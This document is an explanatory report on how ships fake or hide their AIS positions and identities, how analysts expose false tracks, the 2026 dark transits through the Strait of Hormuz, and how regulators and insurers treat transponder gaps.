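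Proof that a crew faked its ship's position is not proof that it was evading sanctions. Lloyd's List describes gas carriers that broadcast false positions while loading liquefied petroleum gas in Russia. The rules on services for Russian oil did not cover this gas in the same way, and none of the cargoes went to Europe, where some imports were banned. The crews were apparently not evading any sanction, and the analysts and sanctions experts whom Lloyd's List asked were puzzled. The crews may have had a commercial reason, or they may have expected stricter rules.

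### False positions, false identities and interference

The simplest kind of false position is one where a ship broadcasts its own identity with the wrong coordinates, as the *Skipper* did off Guyana. Anyone who looked up the ship by name would have seen the wrong location.

A ship with a false identity may report its correct position, but under an IMO number that belongs to another ship or to none. Lloyd's List Intelligence has found tankers using the numbers of ships that were scrapped, in service or under construction, as well as invented numbers. Analysts call a vessel that uses a scrapped ship's number a zombie. RUSI's *‘Zombie’ oil tanker sails in Channel as fears of Russian retaliation grow* (2026) describes one that had also changed its name and flag, apparently to pass for a vessel not under sanctions.

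Two ships can also exchange identities. Near the British Isles, a tanker carrying sanctioned Russian oil approached a fishing vessel, and when they separated each was broadcasting the other's identity, according to FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Waters* (2026). Neither track has a gap or a jump. Checking the ships' sizes might expose the exchange, because a satellite image would show a tanker where AIS reports a fishing boat.

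GNSS interference causes ships to report wrong positions even when their crews are honest. The *Skipper* seems to have been affected for 33 minutes on 5 July, and within hours its operators had probably begun to falsify its track. Many ships and other users of satellite navigation suffer the same interference, so treating every wrong position as a lie would mean accusing many honest crews. But an analyst who blamed interference for all of the *Skipper*'s wrong positions that week would have missed a loading at Kharg Island.

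Comparing a ship's signals with those of other ships is the best way to tell whether its crew faked a position or outside interference caused it. In July 2024, Fortune's *53 Russian oil tankers are currently drifting empty and idle* (2024) reported that six of eight sanctioned tankers off Port Said had signaled positions on the tarmac at Beirut airport at some point in the previous two months. A crew hiding its location would be unlikely to choose an airport, where a tanker obviously can't be, and six crews are unlikely to have chosen the same one. Outside interference is a more plausible explanation, even though all six ships were under sanctions. But where interference is common, a dishonest crew can blame it for a false track.

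### How analysts expose a false track

Analysts look for impossible speeds by dividing the distance between two position reports by the time between them. A tanker making 15 knots would need about 29 hours to travel 800 km (about 430 nautical miles). If two reports that far apart arrive within minutes of each other, at least one is false or two transmitters are using the same identity. Two ships may share an MMSI by mistake, so analysts also need to check whether both signals give the same IMO number, name and size.

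**A reported position over land** is certainly wrong, because a tanker cannot cross a peninsula. This test is less useful for finding the cause of the error, as the Beirut case shows.

If the same ship identity appears in two places at once, at least one of the positions must be false. Radio range can help show which one. If a shore station picks up a message giving a position 800 km away, the transmitter is almost certainly much closer.

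Movement that is too regular can be a sign that a ship's reported position is false. Waves and currents move a ship slightly even at anchor, so its reported coordinates should change too. Lloyd's List Intelligence gives three examples from the waters off Malaysia: one vessel's position stayed fixed, another's moved in a perfect circle, and a third's went back and forth along a straight line. A faulty receiver might also cause a frozen position, but faults are unlikely to produce the same pattern on several ships.

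**Draught changes without a port call.** A loaded tanker sits deeper in the water, so its reported draught should change when it takes on cargo. Lloyd's List's *Tankers mask Russian port calls as sanctions pressure rises* describes three tankers that waited empty for more than a week off Novorossiysk, a Russian port on the Black Sea. They then left for Turkey signalling that they were laden, although their AIS tracks showed neither a port call nor a transfer from another ship. Either the tracks or the reported draughts were wrong. A single odd draught proves little, because crews type the figure in by hand.

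**Images that contradict the reported position** are the most persuasive check, especially if one shows empty water there and another shows the same ship somewhere else. Finding the ship elsewhere requires an analyst to recognise an individual tanker from above. According to Scientific American, TankerTrackers.com has photographed thousands of tankers and built a visual search engine to identify them.

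Some proposed signs are much weaker. The McGill article describes the tanker *Monique* as suspicious because in March 2026 its course was 271° while its bow pointed to 8°, and calls such a difference a common sign of spoofing. But a drifting or anchored ship can point one way while the current carries it another. The *Monique*'s out-of-date arrival estimate is weak evidence too, because it is another entry typed by hand.

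A careful false track can pass tests based on AIS alone. In December 2025, tracking data showed at least two tankers leaving Novorossiysk and following the coasts of Georgia and Turkey, a detour of about 350 miles that might reduce the risk from Ukrainian sea drones. Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Cleave to Turkish Coast to Cut Drone Risks* (2025) warns that the ships might have been giving false positions. The route was possible and the ships had a sensible reason to take it, so only an independent sighting could have shown whether they did.

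### The New Konk and its borrowed names

The *New Konk*, a tanker linked to North Korea, used false positions and a series of false identities. Justin Hastings of the University of Sydney and two colleagues in Singapore reconstructed its history in *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, an article in The Conversation. The ship dates from 1991 and once worked for South Korean firms as the *Woo Bong*. In June 2019 someone photographed it transferring oil at sea to a ship called the *Vifine*. The companies that owned the two ships shared an address in Hong Kong and had registered in the same month.

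In October 2019 the *New Konk* stopped using its own IMO number and MMSI. The following year it broadcast the MMSI of the *Mouson 328*, a similar-looking ship that had switched to a new number. The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea identified the *New Konk* by comparing satellite images with its shape and dimensions. In late 2020 the ship entered a Chinese shipyard with a red deck and left with a green one, a new name (*F.Lonline*) and another MMSI. The new paint would help disguise the ship only if someone was checking AIS identities against pictures.

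The team compared the *New Konk*'s broadcasts with satellite images from March to July 2023 and found that the two often disagreed. In April the ship fell silent for ten days and then reappeared on AIS off southern China, but images showed that it had never left Sansha Bay, farther up the Chinese coast. The crew used false positions to hide much of the ship's later movement as well. Its broadcast track went through the Taiwan Strait, jumped to the South China Sea and returned north, while the ship sailed through the Yellow Sea to North Korea. On 3 July it transferred oil to another vessel, which took the oil to a terminal at Nampo. The crew hid the transfer by going silent on AIS that day, and the ship reappeared soon afterwards with a position in the middle of the Yellow Sea.

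The *New Konk*, which had earlier used other ships' identities, broke down later in 2023, and the team does not know whether it ever sailed again. In June 2025 a vessel in the South China Sea broadcast the *New Konk*'s IMO number, but it was almost certainly a different ship.

UN investigators and academics had followed this vessel for years, but exposure did not stop it. Under UN sanctions, states must prevent such transfers in their exclusive economic zones and keep the ships out of their ports. Hastings and colleagues say that China often ignores violations, and that when a ship has a laundered identity, a port can plausibly claim not to have known which ship it let in. The tanker *Courageous*, which also supplied North Korea, was stopped after it came within reach of a government willing to detain it. Cambodia seized it in March 2020 and held it under a US warrant, and a US court later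 ordered its forfeiture, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Oil Tanker Used to Violate Sanctions Against North Korea*.

### Russian tankers in two places at once

On 27 August 2026 the Russian tanker *Pirop* broadcast one position near the Bosporus, the strait between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and another about 800 km away along the Turkish coast. The *Financial Times* reported the case that October, drawing on work by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London. According to the Ukrainian site h.ua's summary of the main findings, *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea had broadcast fixed positions while they were hundreds of miles away, and six had shown two positions at once.

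The double positions seem to be a side effect of a Turkish rule. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) explains that Turkey requires ships in the strait to transmit their location. Some tankers briefly broadcast their true positions to comply, while the false signal continued. Without the rule, the public might have seen only the false signal. A local authority that requires accurate reports can therefore expose a deception even if it isn't looking for one.

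In the false position data, each ship repeated exactly the same coordinates, with none of the small movements a real vessel makes, and the data for all of them froze at 08:13 UTC. Ollie Ballinger, who tracks the shadow fleet, concluded that the ships were probably using the same devices and software as part of a coordinated scheme. His conclusion is reasonable because independent crews would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same minute, though the data cannot show who organised the scheme.

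Evading sanctions may not have been the main purpose. Ukraine said in late September that it had hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks, and many of the tankers had fitted nets and metal frames against drones. Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence said the behaviour was new among sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea and linked it to Ukrainian attacks and tougher European action. IMO's guidelines could allow a ship to stop broadcasting its position for fear of drones, but a false position can also mislead another ship's officers about where the tanker is.

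### Who counts the false tracks

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | Over 50 tankers a month | False positions during oil transfers off Malaysia, 2025 |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | Nearly half of AIS voyages to the port | Probably simulated visits to Khor al Zubair, first half of 2025 |
| Windward | Over 40 tankers and 93 events | False identities or positions among gas carriers in about a year |

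Both firms sell software that detects this behaviour, and the Lloyd's List Intelligence article ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. They have a commercial reason to present the problem as large and growing, but they also have analysts, images and data that few universities can afford. SkyTruth and news organisations confirmed what the commercial trackers had reported about the *Skipper*, so dismissing the firms' work would be a mistake.

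More seriously, outsiders can't check the counts. Unlike the count of switch-offs by Welch and colleagues, the commercial figures come without a published rule or an error rate, so readers can't tell how a firm separates a deliberate false position from GNSS interference, or how often it counts one long deception as several events. Lloyd's List Intelligence recorded a significant increase in 2025, which could reflect more deception, better software or both.

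Estimates of the fleet's size are even harder to compare. Windward counted over 1,900 "dark fleet" vessels in the third quarter of 2025, while h.ua puts the shadow fleet at 1,229 in 2026. The later count covers only ships above 20,000 tonnes deadweight (a measure of carrying capacity), so the lower number does not necessarily mean that the fleet shrank. CSIS puts the shadow fleet at about 1,000 tankers. None of these figures measures the number of false tracks, since a tanker can belong to the fleet because of its cargo or ownership and still report its position accurately.

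Two economists at the University of Calgary, Lucija Muehlenbachs and Ajornie Taylor, are developing an independent way to find tankers that load at Russian Arctic terminals while AIS places them in the Norwegian Sea, according to FleetLeaks' *Economists Develop Algorithm to Detect Russian Tankers Evading Sanctions in Arctic* (2026). If they publish the method, others could test the commercial totals, at least for that trade.

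### What happened after exposure

The *Skipper* was the first of several tankers that US forces seized. They detained the *Centuries*, another tanker with a long history of false positions, on 20 December 2025. They tried to stop the *Bella 1* the same day and boarded it on 7 January after it fled across the Atlantic. These boardings were part of a campaign against Venezuela's government, and false tracks had been common in the trade for years without provoking anything similar.

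In June 2026 Royal Marines boarded the *Smyrtos*, a sanctioned tanker carrying Russian crude through the English Channel. It was Britain's first boarding of this kind, and it depended on the ship having no flag. Cameroon had removed the *Smyrtos* from its register earlier that month, along with about 35 other ships. Morgan explains in *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (2026) that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel that has no nationality. The *Smyrtos* had passed through the Channel before, when it still had a flag.

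Elsewhere, exposure has had little visible effect. The United States sanctioned the *Monique* on 11 December 2025, and three months later it was still broadcasting, apparently from the Riau Archipelago near Singapore. Malaysia promised in July 2025 to crack down on illicit oil transfers off its coast, where Lloyd's List Intelligence was finding more than 50 tankers a month with false positions.

Operators reacted to the boarding of the *Smyrtos*. Windward found no falsely flagged tankers loading Russian oil in the two months before early September, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). More than 80 vessels moved to the Russian flag between July and September. Nearly all of the 12 tankers with frozen positions in the Black Sea had also adopted the Russian flag within the past year. A foreign navy that caught one of these reflagged tankers sending a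 false position therefore could not board it on the ground that Britain had used against the *Smyrtos*.

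## The Strait of Hormuz in 2026: lawful ships with transponders off

Before 2026, the ships that went dark in the Persian Gulf were mainly tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil. During the war that began in February 2026, ordinary merchant ships also turned off their transponders to avoid Iranian attacks, many with the US Navy's help. US forces were watching the strait from aircraft, warships and satellites, so analysts had a rare independent count to compare with AIS data.

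### From closure to night crossings

On 28 February the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, and Iran closed the strait by threatening to sink commercial ships, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Counts Far More Hormuz Ship Transits Than Commercial Tracking Data Shows* (2026). Until then, more than 100 ships a day had passed through. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iran-linked shipping.

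In early May the Navy tried to protect ships leaving the Gulf, but it soon gave up because Iranian attacks on the first ships frightened other companies away. A few weeks later it tried again more quietly. Navy staff used radio, telephone and chat to direct crews to a mine-free lane near Oman and tell them when to go and what threats to expect. A growing number of ships made the crossing with AIS off.

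The two governments signed a memorandum in Islamabad on 17 June, and traffic briefly recovered. Ships could now choose between two routes. Iran's new Persian Gulf Strait Authority ran the northern route, where owners had to send in their details 48 hours ahead and wait for a permit, according to The Maritime Executive's *Strait of Hormuz Traffic is Beginning to Return*. The United States backed a southern route through Omani waters. The US government declared the ceasefire over on 8 July and resumed the blockade on 14 July.

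By August, Gulf oil companies had chartered tankers to shuttle crude through the strait at night, with their transponders off and a US military escort. These tankers transferred their cargo to customers' tankers in the Gulf of Oman, then returned for more. The Iranian attacks and the US blockade were both continuing on 4 December, according to *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) by UANI, a group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme.

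### The Kiku's crossing

*How the US and Middle East allies flipped the oil script* (Goldman and Egan) follows one of these shuttles, the Greek-owned supertanker *Kiku*. It docked at Qatar's Mesaieed oil terminal on 25 July and was under way with a cargo of crude four days later. Its AIS signal stopped off Dubai shortly after 2 pm on 31 July and returned at 10 am the next day on the other side of the strait. (The article says that the ship passed through the strait on 29 July, which must be a slip, since Mesaieed and Dubai are both inside the Gulf.)

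The *Kiku* anchored near Fujairah alongside another Greek supertanker, the *Nave Electron*, and the two spent a week transferring oil. A satellite image from 7 August shows them together. The *Nave Electron* then left for Ningbo, China. Around 14 August the *Kiku* went dark again, then reappeared inside the Gulf the following afternoon, heading for Qatar.

Public trackers received no signal from the *Kiku* in the strait. But the strait is the only way out of the Gulf by sea, so a position inside the Gulf followed by one outside shows that a ship crossed. Bloomberg used the same reasoning for the *Kiara M*, which had loaded Iraqi crude and appeared off Sohar in Oman a few days later (Energy Connects, *Dark Hormuz Transits Mount in Sign of Bigger Flows*, 2026). The method is reliable but slow, because a crossing can't be confirmed until the crew switches AIS back on or a satellite finds the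 ship.

The *Kiku* stopped broadcasting only for the dangerous part of its trip. It loaded crude, stopped broadcasting for 20 hours, transferred the cargo at sea and then stopped again. This pattern resembles a smuggler's, but the *Kiku* was broadcasting before the crossing and while it lay beside the *Nave Electron*, so anyone could see where the oil had come from and which ship took it.

Ships faced real danger. A drone had hit the *Kiku* a month before it went dark on 31 July, but failed to explode. UKMTO, a British centre that takes reports from merchant ships, lists attacks on two tankers on 31 July in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). The US-led Joint Maritime Information Center, or JMIC (2026), says that on 2 August an outbound tanker in Omani waters turned back after radio threats and a distant explosion, and an inbound tanker reported warning shots.

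### What the transponders missed

Several US government figures for the strait can be compared with commercial figures for roughly the same dates. The commercial figures come from Bloomberg and two data firms, Kpler and S&P, and rely heavily on transponder data.

| Period in 2026 | Commercial tracking | US government |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April to early June | Just over 650 transits (Bloomberg) | Nearly 1,000 transits (Central Command) |
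| August | About 5.8 million barrels of crude a day (Kpler) | 8–9 million barrels of oil a day (Energy Department) |
| Four days to 24 September | Single digits a day | About 30 a day (Navy) |
| 8–11 November | Single to low double digits a day (S&P) | About 34 a day (Navy) |

Military analysts based their spring count on continuous surveillance from air, sea and space. Bloomberg counted 402 outbound and about 260 inbound transits from transponder (AIS) data. If both counts covered the same kinds of ship, AIS missed about a third of the traffic. The military count leaves out small craft such as dhows, so if Bloomberg's includes any, AIS missed an even larger share of the big ships. An unnamed official gave the military figure, and the underlying data are not public. The US government was under pressure to get traffic moving, so it had a reason to prefer a high number.

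More than a third of ships went dark. Jungman's *Dark Hormuz transits* puts the share at 57% of the transits that the tracking firm Vortexa recorded from 1 March. Among loaded ships leaving the Gulf, it was 58.5% in March, 54% in April and 65.2% in May. These shares are compatible with the other figures, because a ship that crosses dark may still be counted in a transponder tally when it reappears on the far side. In June a co-founder of Windward estimated that 50–60% of traffic was "completely dark", meaning that it sailed without AIS, radar, satellite links or radio. Satellites that locate ships by their radio signals would also miss those ships.

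The oil figures are harder to compare. The Energy Department published its estimate without a method that outsiders can check, and Goldman and Egan describe it as roughly double what analysts and trackers would get from transponder data. Kpler's later figures suggest a smaller difference. According to FleetLeaks' *Iran's Strait of Hormuz Blockade Fails to Stop Oil Flows* (2026), crude flows averaged 9.36 million barrels a day in September, up 3.56 million from August, which puts the August average at 5.8 million. The official estimate was about one and a half times that, but it may include refined products, while Kpler's figure covers only crude.

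Some of the September increase was probably real. Hilotin (2026) explains in *Hormuz shipping mystery* that drone attacks had shut the Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea and Saudi Aramco was sending more crude through its Gulf terminals. TankerTrackers.com said its satellite sightings showed that loadings on Saudi Arabia's east coast had risen sevenfold in a month. Yet on 22 September only three commodity ships visibly crossed the strait.

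JMIC (2026) printed the Navy's daily transit figures for September beside commercial ones from S&P. According to its notes to the November figures, the Navy counted only ships it had assisted, while S&P counted only ships the Navy had not assisted, and only cargo-carrying vessels above 1,000 deadweight tons that were not calling at nearby Iranian ports. The two figures should therefore be added together, which gives roughly 40 to 45 transits a day, or about 30% of the 2025 average of 138.

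In early December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) gave the visible share correctly in its headline, but a reader could easily mistake 6% for the share of all traffic still passing through the strait. The same site put oil flows through the strait at 10 to 12 million barrels a day that week, compared with about 15 million barrels of crude a day before the war.

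Daily counts were the most misleading. S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz traffic hits record low of one ship* (2026) reported a single crossing on 16 August, by a tanker that was showing no signal. Two days earlier, satellite photographs had shown rows of ships rounding the Omani coast with no matching AIS tracks. Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists six transits on 17 September, none of them dark. The Navy was counting about 30 a day the following week, so Windward had probably not yet detected the dark ships that crossed on the 17th.

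### Which route the ships took

AIS data also seems to have been misleading about where ships were going. On 10 July, Xinhua's *U.S.-led maritime body insists southern Hormuz route open despite low traffic* (2026) used tracking data to report that most commercial operators had effectively abandoned the southern route. Three days later, gCaptain's *Ships Transit Hormuz in Secret as US and Iran Trade Strikes* (2026) reported that a handful of ships had recently crossed in secret while observable crossings nearly stopped.

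UKMTO found that 12 of 18 outbound ships on AIS in the week to 7 August had used the northern route, and said that operators increasingly favoured it. Schuler (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Push Hormuz Shipping Toward Tehran-Controlled Route*, reported the same shift. But in Kpler's figures for two weeks later that month, more than 80% of transits by ships carrying liquids were either on the Omani route or dark, and the dark ships had probably used that route too.

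Both could be partly right, since the dates and the types of ship differ, and some crews did turn back or go north after attacks. But ships on the Omani route have far more reason to hide from Iran than ships with Iranian permits do, so a sample of ships with AIS on will contain too many from the northern route. UKMTO's own map carries a note that it leaves out silent transits.

News coverage has misreported the 80% figure. *Great Hormuz escape* (Stephen N R, 2026) gives it as the share of traffic that was dark, but the figure also includes ships that used the Omani route with AIS on. CNN, which published Goldman and Egan's article, had to correct its version. Kpler didn't break down the 80% between the two groups in its statement, so the dark share for those weeks is unknown.

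The same bias affects estimates of risk. Of the 16 projectile strikes that UKMTO recorded between 6 July and early August, 14 were on the southern route. Dividing those strikes by the number of visible ships on that route would exaggerate the danger of each crossing, because most ships there were probably invisible. But *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that UKMTO believes most attacks go unreported. Because the counts of both ships and attacks are too low, nobody outside the military can say how dangerous a crossing was.

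### The entry in the logbook

*Dark Transits in Hormuz* (Sharma, 2026) describes switching off AIS as a routine act, from a ship captain's point of view. IMO's guidelines accept security risk as a reason to do so. A captain who thinks AIS poses such a risk orders it off, after consulting the company's security officer where necessary. The duty officer logs the time, position and reason, and later the time AIS came back on. While AIS is off, the ship doesn't broadcast its name, but other sensors can still detect it.

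Turning off AIS may help protect a ship. JMIC reported in November that Iranian attacks, radio challenges and pressure over routes continued "particularly for AIS-on vessels". Dark ships were not safe, though, and Iranian forces have radar, which can detect ships that have AIS off.

Sharma argues that what matters is whether the master can later prove that the motive was security, not concealment. Suppose the *Kiku*'s log for 31 July records that the crew turned off AIS just after 2 pm, at a position off Dubai, because of the threat of attack. An investigator could check the time and position against the last AIS message, and the reason against UKMTO's list of incidents. The terminal's records would show what the ship had loaded. If the Navy had assisted the crossing, its records could confirm the route. A crew that had visited an Iranian terminal with AIS off would find it hard to write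 a log entry that agreed with all these records.

The log is weak evidence without such checks, because the crew writes it. Even a true entry can leave out another reason for turning the transponder off. A master carrying Iranian crude through a war zone fears attack, and could honestly write "security" while also hiding from the blockade.

The US Navy's own procedure relies on cargo papers. Under JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026), neutral ships may be questioned and searched. They should have ready, where applicable, the clearance from their last port, the bill of lading (the receipt for the cargo), the certificate of registry, and a signed letter from their agent at the next port. The notice contains no request for a record of when AIS was off. JMIC expected ships in the Gulf of Oman to keep AIS on unless security threats prevented it.

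The ships that the Navy assisted were dark only to the public, like the American trawlers off Alaska. Many of the earlier dark crossings had little or no coordination with the Navy, and the log may be the main record of those crossings.

### False positions on the ships that kept transmitting

Leaving AIS on did not guarantee a correct track. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November jamming was affecting navigation systems on up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. UKMTO was receiving fewer reports of GNSS interference in August than at the peak in March, but in November JMIC said that interference in the Gulf had increased.

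Counterfeit signals harm tracking more than jamming does, because the ship's AIS keeps broadcasting, but with false positions. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that one antenna can imitate all the satellites at once. Ships in the Gulf appeared to sail in circles, even when they were not moving. The circles may be the default setting of cheap spoofing equipment, so a circular track in the Gulf is much weaker evidence against a crew than the one off Malaysia.

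Other crews then see the false positions on their own charts. Humphreys calls the result "chaos" in Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz*, which also says that more than 100 untracked vessels were moving through a strait 21 miles wide at its narrowest. A loaded supertanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn. Switching AIS off raises the risk of collision, but by less when the positions on the screen are already wrong.

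Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* says that both sides, not only Iran, were probably interfering with satellite navigation signals, and that Gulf states may have done so over their own shores to divert Iranian drones. Lloyd's List also reports that both sides were using these methods. It counted 117 bulk carriers, 100 product tankers, 86 chemical tankers, 77 crude tankers and 72 container ships among the vessels affected, which suggests that the interference did not target any one trade.

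In late October, the Dutch survey company Fugro told Reuters that its ships still sometimes could not operate in the Gulf because they had no navigation signal (MarineLink, *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit*, 2026). The company was fitting new antennas and software to filter out the jamming.

### Cover for sanctioned tankers

When most tankers cross with their transponders off, a missing signal no longer distinguishes the ones carrying Iranian oil. Ship-to-ship transfers also became weaker evidence of Iranian cargo. CNN saw more than a dozen in the Gulf of Oman over two days in August, and a transfer of Iranian oil nearby would look much the same from above. GNSS interference can also hide such transfers by obscuring a ship's true location, Lloyd's List notes. Iran-linked tankers were still using false flags, hidden ownership and covert transfers near Iraq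 in June, according to The Maritime Executive, although a temporary US waiver allowed Iran to sell its crude at the time.

The benefit was probably limited to hiding from people who depend on public data, such as buyers, insurers and journalists. The US Navy did not depend on that data. By 11 November, US forces had turned back nearly 150 commercial ships and disabled five, and the renewed blockade had cut off much of Iran's oil income. Later that month they extended the blockade to ships that take on Iranian cargo at sea (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Naval Blockade Now Covers Vessels That Load Iranian Cargo at Sea*, 2026), which suggests that these transfers had been a way around it.

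An active transponder was not a sign of good conduct either. UKMTO's lists of flags for early August cover about 40 crossings by ships with AIS on, and UKMTO marked five of the flags as false.

On 22 November an Iranian supertanker, the *Khat Shekan*, appeared on some tracking sites, apparently leaving the Gulf with a full cargo for China. By the next day its signals placed it past the American warships, which would have made it the first to get through since July. It had no IMO number or earlier voyages, and several tracking services had no record of it. MarineTraffic concluded that the signals were spoofed. Analysts quoted in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) thought that the ship, whose name means "Line Breaker", might not exist and that Iran might be sending a message. A false track using a real tanker's name and IMO number would have been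 harder to dismiss, because by then real tankers regularly disappeared from tracking on one side of the strait and reappeared on the other.

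## How regulators, charterers and insurers treat a gap

The crews that crossed the Strait of Hormuz with AIS off had a valid reason under IMO's guidelines, but they may still have to explain the gap to a flag state, a port, a bank or the next company that wants to hire the ship. Some of the rules are only advice to ask about a gap, while some contracts let a customer cancel as soon as the transponder stops.

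| Rule | Silence that triggers action | Who must explain | Accepted reasons | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US advisory, 2020 | A "significant" period or a repeated pattern | The ship's owner, in practice | Any that SOLAS allows; poor transmission | Each company or port |
| IMO resolution, 2023 | Any, if the crew meant to avoid detection | Not specified | Not specified | The port state |
| EU port ban, 2023 | No fixed length, but longer silences look worse | The ship, when asked | Imminent danger; high-risk waters; a short accident | The national authority |
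| Panama's rule, 2019 | Any | The ship or its owner | Equipment faults; prior permission | The ship registry |
| BIMCO's charter clause, 2021 | Any that the owner knows to be outside IMO's guidelines | The owner, within 72 hours | Any in the guidelines; breakdown; honest mistake | The charterer, then a court or arbitrator if the owner objects |
| Other charter clauses | Often any | Often nobody | Often none | The charterer |

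### A warning sign to investigate

In May 2020 the US State Department, the Coast Guard and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, published *Guidance to Address Illicit Shipping and Sanctions Evasion Practices*. The advisory focuses on Iran, North Korea and Syria. Its main statement on AIS is only that disruption or manipulation "may indicate" illicit activity. The agencies accept that a crew may switch AIS off for safety and that poor transmission can also cause a gap.

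They give no number of hours. Insurers should look into any significant silence that SOLAS does not excuse. Commodity traders and charterers (companies that hire ships) should check a ship's past two years for a pattern of gaps, and consider dropping clients who keep using ships with such a pattern. A port authority may want to investigate a ship that "cannot account for its AIS history". The explanation therefore has to come from the ship, although no law requires it to give one.

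Some proposals would make a gap easier to explain later. Owners could collect LRIT positions every three hours, and flag registries could require notice within 24 hours when LRIT stops transmitting. Registries could also work with classification societies, which inspect ships against technical standards, to put a "soft lock" on AIS equipment. The crew could still switch the equipment off in an emergency but could not change its settings by hand during a voyage. The society would check the log of changes at the annual inspection.

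All of this guidance is formally voluntary. A former Treasury adviser quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Issues Maritime Advisory on Sanctions for Ship Owners, Insurers* (2020) took the advisory to mean that shipping companies had to check much more carefully or risk breaking US sanctions. A company that turns out to have carried Iranian oil will want to show that it followed the advice.

Banks face a firmer rule, which the advisory mentions in a footnote. A US bank should file a suspicious activity report if a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. An unexplained gap in a voyage the bank is financing could be one of those facts, although the rule is not specific to shipping.

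OFAC had already given insurers more specific advice, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Puts Shipping Community on Notice with Expanded Guidance on Sanctions Evasion*. It advised them to research the AIS history of ships carrying oil in the East China Sea, either before offering cover or when a claim arrives. It also advised third-party liability insurers to include an AIS "switch-off clause" for ships at risk. The 2020 advisory adds that insurers could warn clients that an unjustified switch-off may lead to cancellation. Because some of these checks happen only when a claim arrives, a gap that nobody asked about at the time could cause problems with a claim after an accident.

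### Closer inspection in port

IMO has no power to take specific action against the shadow fleet itself (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Expresses Grave Concern as it Moves to Rein in Shadow Fleet*), so in 2023 its Assembly adopted a resolution urging governments to act. Port states that learn of ships intentionally avoiding detection, for example by switching off their transponders, "should subject such ships to enhanced inspections" (MarineLink, *IMO Adopts Tougher Resolution to Tackle Illicit 'Shadow' Fleet*).

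An inspection is only a modest delay for an honest ship. But the decision to inspect depends on the crew's intention, which officials can't determine from a gap alone, so they have to judge the crew's motive before the inspection that might settle it.

Iran objected that the resolution used controversial terms without precise definitions that every member could accept. Russia had complained earlier that the IMO was giving up its impartial role under outside pressure. Both governments have an obvious interest in the trade that the resolution targets, but Iran's point about definitions is fair. Shipping lawyers made a similar objection to the EU's port ban.

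### The EU port ban

The EU's ban is in Article 3ec of Regulation 833/2014, its main set of trade sanctions on Russia (LexBlog reproduces the operative part). Since 24 July 2023, member states may not admit a ship to their ports or locks if the authorities have "reasonable cause to suspect" that it illegally switched off or interfered with its AIS on the way. The ban covers only ships carrying Russian crude or petroleum products that fall under the EU's import ban or its price cap, which limits what buyers elsewhere may pay if they use European shipping services. The switch-off must also breach SOLAS.

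Article 3eb applies a similar ban to suspicious transfers of oil between ships. It also denies access to ships that fail to give 48 hours' notice of any transfer within a member state's exclusive economic zone.

Before the ban took effect, lawyers complained that it would be hard to apply without an agreed definition of deceptive practices, according to Lloyd's List's *Looming EU shipping sanctions raise enforcement concerns*. The European Commission responded with guidance that is now part of its *Consolidated FAQs on the implementation of Council Regulation No 833/2014* (2022). The guidance confirms that deliberately false positions count as interference. A short interruption may be accidental, and the crew should log it, but a longer one suggests suspicious activity.

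The Commission doesn't give a fixed limit for the length of a gap. Officials should weigh how often the ship went silent, for how long and where, whether its route before and after made sense, and the ship's explanation when asked. They should also consider public reports of illegal oil operations nearby. A fixed limit would be easier for masters to follow, but a dishonest crew could keep every silence just under it.

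The guidance also seems to apply a different test from Article 3ec. Under the article, suspicion of an illegal switch-off is enough to keep out a ship carrying the oil in question. The Commission tells officials to look for signs that the ship is breaching the import ban or the price cap, and treats AIS as one sign among several. If a tanker has an unexplained gap but can prove that its cargo was sold below the cap, it should be kept out under the article's wording but might be let in under the Commission's approach. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding ruling on which test applies.

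The ban is narrow in some ways. The voyage begins when the ship loads the oil, so a tanker that went dark on its way to a Russian terminal falls outside Article 3ec. The ban ends when the authorities drop their suspicion or the ship unloads the cargo somewhere else. But selling the ship doesn't lift the ban, and trying another port shouldn't get around it, because the first country has to alert the others.

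The EU already bans most seaborne imports of Russian oil, so the port ban probably matters most to tankers taking that oil elsewhere. They may stop at an EU port for fuel if they can document that the cargo complies with the price cap.

### Panama's automatic alert

Panama's rule comes closest of the official rules to an automatic penalty. The country had the world's largest merchant fleet in 2020, with about 8,000 ships, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Under Panama Maritime Authority's *Resolution No. 106-048-DGMM* (2019), switching off either AIS or LRIT sends an alert to the registry, which opens an investigation. If the ship has no technical justification, its owner faces a fine of up to $10,000, and in serious cases the ship can lose its registration. Owners and masters must report any malfunction immediately.

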